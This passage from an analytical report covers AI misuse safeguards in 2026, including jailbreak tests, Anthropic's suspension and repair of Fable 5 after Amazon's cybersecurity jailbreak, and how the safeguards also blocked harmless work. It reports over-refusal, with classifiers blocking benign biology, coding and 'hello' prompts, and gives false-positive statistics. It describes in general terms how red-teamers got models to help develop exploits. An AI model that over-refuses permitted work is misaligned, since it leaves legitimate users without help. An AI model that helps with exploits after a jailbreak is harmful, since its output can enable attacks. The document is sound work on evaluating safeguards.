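This estimate has weaknesses. The participants may have been less skilled than AISI's team, and many may have stopped before they knew the system well. An earlier Anthropic bounty also missed universal jailbreaks that experts outside the programme used to defeat the company's cascade of classifiers. AISI's progress makes it more likely that a longer test would have found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak soon after launch, but Anthropic considers it narrow, so it does not contradict the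 bounty result.

Anthropic says it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the September update. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so if Anthropic was using that scale, the statement does not rule out a jailbreak one level down. Fable 5.1 also had less outside scrutiny. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI presumably could not attack Fable 5.1's safeguards before launch either.

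The CyScenarioBench results for Claude Opus 5.5 are not comparable, because apparently nobody was trying to get past the classifiers. The results show that the classifiers recognise a plainly described attack.

### Tests of Astra's full safeguards

OpenAI also tested Astra together with its classifiers. Cybersecurity jailbreaks reported for earlier models no longer led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, and systematic variations on established attacks also failed. But automated searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has added mitigations and is still testing them against new attacks.

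One part of this search took about 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing for the attacking models. OpenAI's red-teamers could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which customers cannot see, so an outside attacker would probably have needed more attempts to find the same jailbreaks.

Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the system and were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the work. The firms may still have obtained forbidden answers that did not qualify.

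In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the dangerous biology requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may disagree with SecureBio about whether some of the remaining 17.1% should be refused, and SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers that get through vary in how risky they are. Even so, some harmful requests may succeed without a jailbreak.

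### Whether the extra effort deters attackers

AISI's record supports the view that no safeguard is impervious, and OpenAI itself thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with today's methods. But the best safeguards take much more work to defeat than they used to, which is all the providers' case requires. The time needed to defeat them in AISI's biology tests rose from minutes to hours, and Fable 5 may have raised it to hundreds of hours for people like those in the bug bounty.

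Whether the added expense is enough depends on the attacker. If expert time costs $200 an hour, seven hours cost $1,400 and 330 hours cost $66,000. Either sum might put off someone acting out of curiosity or a grudge. A gang that expects a $1 million ransom could easily afford both, and a government could even more easily. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get around its safeguards. One person can also do the expensive work and then sell or share the jailbreak, so everyone else pays very little.

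Red-teaming cannot show when real attackers give up, because testers are hired to keep trying. Providers' logs would be more useful. If most accounts that attempted serious misuse stopped after a few blocked requests, the safeguards would at least be driving people away, although the logs could not show whether those people went to another model.

Investigations of real attacks could fill that gap by recording which models the attackers used and whether they had to jailbreak them. GTG-1002 got Claude to do most of its work in 2025, so Anthropic's safeguards at the time failed to deter at least one well-resourced group. If investigators now found similar groups using weaker or open-weight models, that would suggest stricter classifiers had helped. If they still found such groups jailbreaking frontier models, hundreds of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak would be much less reassuring.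 The black-market price of a working jailbreak would also be useful evidence, since it should rise if jailbreaks become harder to find or stop working sooner.

AISI could also repeat its timed tests on each major release, with the same subject, the same level of access and a comparable team. Adding a group of novices would show whether safeguards stop the people who depend most on the model's help. A safeguard that AISI's experts can defeat in an afternoon might take a novice months or longer, and for biological weapons in particular, how long the novice takes may matter more.

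## Repairing safeguards after release

Testers keep finding jailbreaks even in the best-defended models, so it matters how quickly a provider can repair its safeguards. The provider of a closed model can update them for everyone at once, because every request passes through servers it controls. Users do not have to install anything, and attackers cannot keep using the old version.

### What a provider can change

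The quickest repairs only change a setting. A provider can lower a classifier's threshold, tighten the rules for one account, close the account, or choose a different fallback model. By August 2026, Anthropic had moved Fable 5's blocked biology questions to a newer fallback model, and users of its apps got the change automatically.

Lowering a threshold is crude but can serve as a stopgap. The provider blocks nearly everything that resembles the fault, accepts many false positives, and loosens the safeguard once it has a better classifier. Anthropic took a similar approach when it launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked almost every question on the subject. According to the company, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

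Retraining a classifier takes longer, and some faults need a new design. A year after the original system, Anthropic's researchers described an exchange classifier that fixed a weakness retraining alone could not fix.

A provider can also withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for every customer in under five hours. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that developers' automated work froze mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Less drastic changes can disrupt customers too. A company that tested its software against Fable 5 one week may get new refusals the next, and it has no way to keep the version it tested.

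### Why released weights are different

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and companies that host the model may adopt it. But the old copies still work, and the developer cannot update or recall them and may not know who has them.

People are often slow to install security updates for ordinary software too. But an update to a web browser protects the person who installs it, which gives most people a reason to install it. A safeguard on an AI model is there to stop the user from doing something, so the people who most need to be stopped are the least likely to install it.

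An order like the one in June would also have had little effect on weights that people abroad had already downloaded. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman that it was unclear how the US government would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer guardrails.

Closed models have this advantage only while their weights stay secret, because a provider could not repair a stolen copy either.

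### The steps of a repair

A repair begins when somebody reports a fault or the provider notices one in its own traffic. Staff then have to reproduce it. They repeat the attack to see how often it works, try variations, and check whether the same approach gets more dangerous output from the model.

At this stage, the provider can search stored traffic for other people who used the same technique and see how they worded it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives this kind of research as a reason for the company's 30-day retention rule.

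Next, the developers need training examples. A report may contain only a few prompts, and a classifier trained on those alone could learn their exact wording and miss paraphrases. The developers therefore generate many variations, along with similar harmless requests, as they do when they first build a classifier.

Providers sometimes have to change a classifier's rules before retraining it. Before Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then generated new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still blocked harmful and dual-use research. The process took several weeks. That update was meant to reduce false positives, but the same steps apply when a classifier lets too much through.

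Retraining can also bring back an old fault, so developers rerun earlier jailbreaks as a regression test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from all previous testing periods and did a new round of red-teaming.

These tests need a lot of attempts. If a repaired classifier blocks ten attempts out of ten, the true success rate of the attack could still be as high as 26%, because an attack with that success rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. To be equally confident that the success rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 attempts without a success:

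$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Checking for false positives takes even more data because they are rare. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of ordinary exchanges and retraining raises this to 0.06%. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, expected wrongful blocks would rise from five to six, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Detecting it reliably would take hundreds of thousands of exchanges. A provider can get that many by running the new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its combined system in December 2025.

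Finally, the provider deploys the new safeguard, which may not happen everywhere at once because cloud companies also sell access to the model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic restored it in its own products first and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible. The delay only inconvenienced customers, because the model was still offline on those services. But if a provider repaired a model while it was still running, attackers could use any reseller that was late to update its safeguards.

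### Learning from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a defence could learn to block a new jailbreak from very few examples. Nobody had built a model that resisted every attack, so the paper proposed that developers also learn to block each new kind of attack soon after seeing it.

"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" introduces a benchmark that tests how well defences block several known jailbreak strategies after adapting to a few successful prompts from each. A language model writes many similar prompts, a step the paper calls jailbreak proliferation. The paper compares five ways of using these extra prompts, and fine-tuning an input classifier on them worked best. With one example of each strategy, this classifier reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same kind and more than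 15 for variants that differed more from the examples.

The difference matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Suppose a jailbreak works 48% of the time before a repair. A 240-fold reduction would lower this to 0.2%, and the attacker would need about 500 attempts for one success. A 15-fold reduction would lower it to 3.2%, or one success in about 31 attempts. An attacker who changes technique after a repair could therefore regain some of the lost success rate.

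Mrinank Sharma co-wrote the paper and was also first author of *Constitutional Classifiers*, which came out less than three months later. *Constitutional Classifiers* applied a similar idea before release instead of waiting for an attack. Anthropic's public test of those classifiers in February 2025 did not show how well they would have held up with repairs, because the company made none that week.

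### The Amazon report and the suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is the best-documented repair of a commercial model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the company had notified the government of the 9 June release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected.

Within days, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

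Accounts differ on whom Amazon told first. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that Amazon went to the Commerce Department before Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's account is probably more reliable, since they spoke to more than half a dozen people involved and give a detailed sequence of events.

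By their account, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. According to Axios, at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

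On 12 June, the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and contained no specific details of the security concern. It covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export wherever that person is. By about 10 p.m., nobody could use either model.

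Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Stokel-Walker that the administration used export controls as a legal tool, but that its real goal was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models.

How much the jailbreak unlocked is still disputed. Fox Business reported the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies had reached the full cyber abilities of the Mythos model. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. In later tests, Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the results. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

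The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of the Amazon report, although much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Amazon said it does not share details of its discussions with governments, and little is known about what the other five companies found or whether it was any different.

### How long the repair took

Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days, but Anthropic needed only part of that time to retrain a classifier. The public record shows roughly when the technical work and the government's decisions happened.

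| Date | Technical work | Government decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic reviews the reported technique and considers it minor | The Commerce Department imposes export controls |
| 14–16 June | Senior technical staff from Anthropic meet officials in Washington | Talks end with the controls still in place |
| 26 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acknowledges "significant progress" on the risks of both models | A small group of US organisations may use Mythos 5 again |
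| 27 June | No published change | Some agencies consider Fable 5 safe to return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) have yet to approve it |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces the retrained classifier | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to Anthropic's own products | None |

Anthropic has not said when it started or finished the new classifier. The best evidence is an Axios report on 27 June that some agencies were already satisfied. If they were judging the repaired version, the classifier was ready within about 15 days of the order, possibly much sooner, and at least the last three days went on approvals. If they were instead satisfied with the original safeguards, the report doesn't show when Anthropic finished the repair.

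Part of the delay came from disagreement over what Anthropic had to achieve. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. No known technique could have met that demand. The government evidently accepted less, because when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic still expected people to find jailbreaks. Even after the partial approval on 26 June, Wingrove and Metz (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had been required to do (*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

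That approval covered only Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Approving Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who would use each model, because only a few vetted defenders would have Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

The government also imposed the controls much faster than it lifted them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Restoring Fable 5 involved several agencies, including the Pentagon and the NSA. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "ensure alignment across the U.S. Government".

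The June case is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic would repair a fault it considered serious, because it considered this one minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would not have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access. Once the model was offline, a slow repair inconvenienced customers but gave attackers no extra time. They could have used the technique on Fable 5 for less than four days, from its release on 9 June to the evening of 12 June.

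### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic reports that the retrained classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the model may provide some information when the technique does get through, but in too little detail to help an attacker. It has not said how many attempts the 99% figure is based on or how many variations of the technique it tried, so the classifier could be much weaker against a modified version.

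CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair, and the Miami Herald reported that CAISI had approved the new version. But according to Anthropic, CAISI praised both versions equally, so its praise does not show how much the repair improved the safeguards. CAISI's own results would be more useful, but the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

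The repair also led the classifier to flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted this in order to block work that it considered unlikely to be dangerous, but by September it had decided to allow much of that work. When it released Fable 5.1, it began to let users look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Under that rule, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June would probably be allowed, but the exploit demonstration would not.

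This supports Anthropic's claim that the original fault was minor. The repair still has a purpose, because a technique that gets a harmless answer past a classifier may also work on more dangerous requests. A provider has to study the technique to find out, and may reasonably block it in the meantime.

### Rapid response in 2026

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also began forming a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. An example would be a jailbreak that somebody is already using to cause devastating damage to banks or power grids. OpenAI said it would use its own 24-hour rapid-response programme for new findings about Astra.

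Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so officials can test them independently. The letter that lifted the controls made some of this cooperation a condition. According to Thomas and colleagues, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

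Neither company set a deadline for completing repairs when it announced these measures. Outsiders could judge the measures better if providers published the dates of each serious report, the first mitigation and the final repair, even if they kept the technique secret.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the government have a standing process too. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variations, test them on models from several companies, and then decide how serious the problem is. The response could range from fixing the single jailbreak to changing the safeguards more broadly, requiring identity checks or withdrawing the model. Under such a process, officials could have tested other models before restricting Fable 5 in June, which they did about a day after Jassy's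 call to Bessent.

### Faults that come to light late

All of these measures begin when the provider learns of a jailbreak, and an attacker has no reason to report one. Suppose a provider takes ten days to notice that an attacker is using a jailbreak and two more to block it. Halving the response time would shorten the attacker's access from twelve days to eleven, while halving the detection time would shorten it to seven. For jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, better monitoring may therefore help more than faster retraining.

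Skilled attackers may also find new techniques faster than a provider can retrain its classifiers. CNAS notes that before Fable 5's release, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Few attackers have AISI's skill or its access to the system. A provider facing one who does would also need to use its faster tools, such as temporary thresholds and account bans.

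Outside testers cannot always confirm that a repair worked, either, as AISI found with GPT-5.5.

A repair also can't take back answers that the model has already given. In cybersecurity, defenders can sometimes make such an answer useless by fixing the flaw it describes. Mozilla, for example, used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and then fixed them. An attacker with a list of the same flaws could no longer use it against people who had updated Firefox. Defenders can't do the same for many dangerous answers in biology, because instructions for making a pathogen more harmful could remain useful for years. If the provider still has the logs, it can at least find out who received such an answer and alert the authorities.

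## How much legitimate work is blocked

Tightening a classifier to stop one jailbreak usually also blocks more people who mean no harm. Anthropic accepted this when it repaired Fable 5 in June, and it had already accepted much more blocking of harmless users at launch.

### The safety margin

With Fable 5, Anthropic widened its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, so that its classifiers would miss fewer harmful ones. At launch, the margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research and because its models had become better at practical science. It gave the example of the adeno-associated virus, which carries gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class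 models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Gene therapy researchers need this ability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic announced in its developer guide that Claude Fable 5 would fall back to Opus 4.8 on "every topic related to biology and cybersecurity". It did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate legitimate uses from harmful ones, and it did not want to delay the model while it built one. A spokesperson quoted in Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) called the safeguards "overly conservative" and said Anthropic believed this was necessary for a safe release.

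Anthropic has used the term "false positive" in two ways. In August, it meant very low-risk requests inside the safety margin. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it means requests that Anthropic does not intend the classifier to block, and Anthropic mentions separately that the classifier blocks some benign requests out of caution. Under the system card's definition, a provider could widen its safety margin, block more harmless work and still report no increase in false positives.

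### What users ran into

In launch week, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. Business Insider had the same problem with basic questions about cancer, and Silicon Canals reported that asking what a prion is (a misfolded protein that can cause brain disease) also triggered the switch. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

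Programmers complained too. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the security specialist Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code led to a downgrade, although writing secure code is ordinary good practice. He suspected the classifiers reacted to any word associated with cybersecurity. When Anthropic replaced its hidden restriction on frontier AI work with a visible fallback, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

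According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, had nearly every session on his account switch models on the first turn, including one in which he had typed only "hello". Fable 5's classifiers also check background text such as stored memory, which might explain the switches, but Famulare said the conversation contained no files from his project.

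Complaints like these show that mistakes happened but not how often. A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, ran Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that researchers often use to compare language models. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
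|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the gap between biology and mathematics is far too large to be. The overall figure of 36% means little because it depends on how many of the eight subjects were close to biology.

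The zero for computer security counts against Suiche's theory, since exam questions on the subject are full of security vocabulary. The classifier probably targeted practical tasks, such as writing or checking code, and sometimes misclassified ordinary programming as security work.

### Sessions, requests and professions

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, which is compatible with all of these complaints. Suppose people hold 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and 50 of those sessions are biologists'. In 40 of the biologists' sessions and ten of the others, the classifiers block one request. Each block comes halfway through the session, and the weaker model answers the last ten requests, including the blocked one.

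| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions with a fallback | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Requests that set off a classifier | 50 of 20,000 (0.25%) |
| Requests that the weaker model answered | 500 of 20,000 (2.5%) |
| Biologists' sessions with a fallback | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Other people's sessions with a fallback | 10 of 950 (1%) |

The provider's classifiers could block only one request in 400 overall and still make the model nearly unusable for a biologist. A small percentage can also amount to many interrupted sessions. The Register put Claude's users at 18 to 30 million. If one million of them used Fable 5 once a day, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 interrupted sessions daily.

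Outside evaluators found that the safeguards affected some kinds of work much more than others. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collected their results from June. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a mixture of ten tests, recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long practical tasks, fallback occurred about 35% of the time. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

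Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

Fallback rates also leave out people who stop using the model. If half the biologists in the example stopped using it, the share of sessions with a fallback would drop from 5% to about 3% with no change to the classifier. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

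### Why most flags are false

Misuse is rare, so even a very precise classifier mostly stops harmless people. Anthropic's combined system of probe and classifier flagged 0.05% of real traffic in its December 2025 test. Suppose a provider with that flag rate handles 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful:

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 50{,}000 \text{ flags}$$

Even if the classifier catches every harmful exchange, the other 49,900 flags, or 99.8% of the total, are false. If it misses some, slightly more are false. This happens because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by a million to one, even though the classifier wrongly flags only about one harmless exchange in 2,000.

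The classifier can still be useful. A reviewer who read only flagged exchanges could find one harmful exchange in every 500, compared with one in a million in a random sample of traffic. Blocking is justified only if stopping one harmful exchange is worth interrupting 499 harmless ones. If each interruption costs a user the equivalent of $1 in lost time and a poorer answer, stopping one harmful exchange costs users $499. That would be worthwhile if the exchange had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that did $1 billion of damage, because the expected damage would be $1,000.

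Whether the blocks are justified depends on the flag rate. If the provider widened its safety margin until it flagged 1% of exchanges, it would interrupt about 10,000 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. Those interruptions would cost about $10,000, and the same danger would no longer justify them. These prices are invented, and nobody knows the real chance that a blocked answer would have led to a disaster. But a provider can reasonably accept far more false alarms over biological weapons than over minor software bugs.

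### The August biology update

Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards on 7 August 2026, two months after launch. It said it had initially blocked almost every biology question because Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex tasks and significantly help someone developing a weapon. It also cited the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

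Raising the threshold alone might not have helped much. In the MMLU test, the classifier blocked school biology questions at least as often as virology questions, so a higher threshold could have let both through. Anthropic instead retrained the classifier on rules that described harmless uses in more detail.

In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 should now answer users' questions about their symptoms or lab results, help students learn biology, and give clinicians more help with their work. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it again reported an 85% cut, this time for benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, measured from Fable 5's launch. The September figure therefore describes the August improvement rather than a second cut of the same size.

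An 85% drop in fallbacks can leave virologists no better off, because virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. If patients and students accounted for 85 of every 100 fallbacks and professional researchers for the other 15, Anthropic could achieve that drop by unblocking all the patients and students while still blocking every researcher. Its verified-access programme for life scientists helps only those who qualify.

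The update's effect on safety is harder to judge. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement includes no figures for how much the old and new classifiers missed. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, but also that the safety margin is narrower, which leaves less room for error.

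Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested an input filter on a small open-weight model. Without the filter, the model answered 73.2% of 720 prompts labelled harmful and refused 1.2% of 250 harmless ones. Adding the filter cut the share of harmful prompts answered to 2.4% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 10.8%. The harmless prompts were designed to sound dangerous, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

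Cognetti and Krishnamachari then tried a second design, which let the model answer prompts with middling scores and checked the answer before releasing it. The share of harmless prompts refused fell to 4.0%, but the share of harmful prompts answered rose to 5.6%. Much of the apparent improvement came from answering more harmful prompts. When both designs refused the same share of harmless prompts, the second had only a modest advantage, which did not appear consistently on prompts set aside for checking.

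### Coding after the July repair

The retrained cybersecurity classifier reached users when Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters blocked many software development tasks.

The best before-and-after evidence is a vendor's test of its own benchmarks. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the scores of the June and July versions:

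| Type of task | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: debugging from production data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the loss was in debugging, which fits Anthropic's warning about the new classifier. The combined software score fell from about 65% to 54.8%, still well above the 45.3% that Opus 4.8 scored alone.

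Mercor did not publish fallback rates, but its scores allow a rough estimate. About half of the software tasks would have fallen back to Opus 4.8 in July, assuming that none fell back in June and that Opus 4.8 did as well on the blocked tasks as it usually does. The true share could be lower, because switching models halfway through a task may itself lower the score.

Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity safeguards in September and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. If the comparison was with the July classifier, part of the reduction also reversed July's increase. Requests for penetration testing, exploit development and scans of compiled programs still went to Opus models.

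The safeguards probably still hindered ordinary coding somewhat. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two models have the same weights, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap.

### Interruptions on Astra

OpenAI warned before Astra's release that legitimate work can trigger either the safeguards against misuse or the monitor for unauthorised actions by the model. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, the task stops, so a company could lose a night's work if nobody is watching.

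Long tasks are especially exposed. If each step had a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms were independent, a task of 500 steps would have a 22% chance of at least one:

$$1 - 0.9995^{500} \approx 0.22$$

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for API customers, says that OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI expects this to affect "only a small portion of traffic" but gives no rate. As with Anthropic's session figure, that small portion could still include much of a security researcher's traffic.

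### Whether the early release was worth it

Anthropic argues that without a blunt classifier it would have had to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. The more precise biology classifier arrived 59 days after launch, which supports this claim. It might have taken even longer without the release, since Anthropic uses stored traffic to find false positives. Most users had no interest in biology or hacking and would have waited for no benefit. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 could still use the model that was available before the launch.

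That is a good defence of the launch, with some exceptions. Developers who had not turned on fallback got a refusal, and in Claude Code some blocks appeared as errors that could halt a larger automated job. The defence is weaker for the July classifier, which took debugging help away from people who had used it in June, although Anthropic was then under government pressure to fix the fault. It also weakens with time, because the need to release quickly in June does not explain why a safeguard is still broad in December. To justify keeping it broad, Anthropic has to show that the remaining blocks prevent serious harm.

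Providers could settle much of this by publishing fallback rates per request and per session, broken down by subject and type of customer, and the number of customers who left. Independent reviewers could then read a random sample of blocked exchanges and sort them into harmful requests, ambiguous requests, deliberate blocks in the safety margin, and mistakes. A sample of 1,000 would give each share to within about three percentage points. Providers would also have to run the old and new classifiers on the same attacks and publish both miss rates to show that fewer blocks did not mean weaker protection.

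The effect of each block on performance also matters. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The switch may have lowered the pass rate, or the blocked tasks may have been harder. Running the blocked tasks on Mythos would distinguish between these explanations. Outsiders without access to Mythos can't do that, but they can repeat a fixed set of harmless tasks after every update and count the switches, which Claude Code records in its logs.

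## What safeguards achieve when other models can do similar work

A safeguard always makes things worse for the harmless users it blocks, but it prevents harm only if the attackers it blocks can't get equally good help elsewhere. In 2026, attackers could choose among closed models with very different safeguards and open-weight models whose safeguards nobody can enforce.

### Harm with and without the guarded model

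A safeguard can prevent only the harm that the guarded model would add beyond the attacker's best alternative. This added harm is the model's uplift. The alternative might be another company's model, an open-weight model, ordinary hacking software or a hired expert, but it counts only if the attacker could get and use it.

Suppose *N* attackers want to use a guarded model. Each would succeed with probability *m* if they could use it freely and with probability *a* if they used their best alternative. If the safeguard stops a share *s* of them, and everyone it stops switches to the alternative, then:

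$$\text{attacks prevented} = N \times s \times (m - a)$$

In an invented example, 1,000 attackers each have a 20% chance of success with the guarded model.

| Best alternative | Chance of success with it | Attacks prevented if the safeguard stops 90% of attackers | Attacks prevented if it stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | 1% | 171 | 188 |
| A model that is slower or needs more skill | 12% | 72 | 79 |
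| An equal model | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Improving a safeguard from 90% to 99% might take a provider months. The improvement prevents 17 more attacks if attackers have nothing comparable and seven more if their alternative is slower. If they have an equal model, it prevents none, and the safeguard still blocks harmless users.

Some attackers will give up when blocked instead of switching to another model, so a safeguard may do a little good even when an equally capable model exists. The best alternative also differs from person to person. A criminal group with its own programmers can run an open-weight model on rented servers, while a teenager with a grudge may never get one working.

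When Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers flag a request, it goes to a fallback model, Opus 4.8. The classifiers therefore withhold only the capabilities that the Mythos model has beyond those of Opus 4.8. This design makes sense if Anthropic assumes that attackers can already get roughly what Opus 4.8 offers.

### The comparison after the Amazon report

In June, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report that had led to Fable 5's suspension. It found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The report demonstrated one exploit, and all eight models Anthropic tested could reproduce it. The eight were those three, GPT-5.4 and four other Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025.

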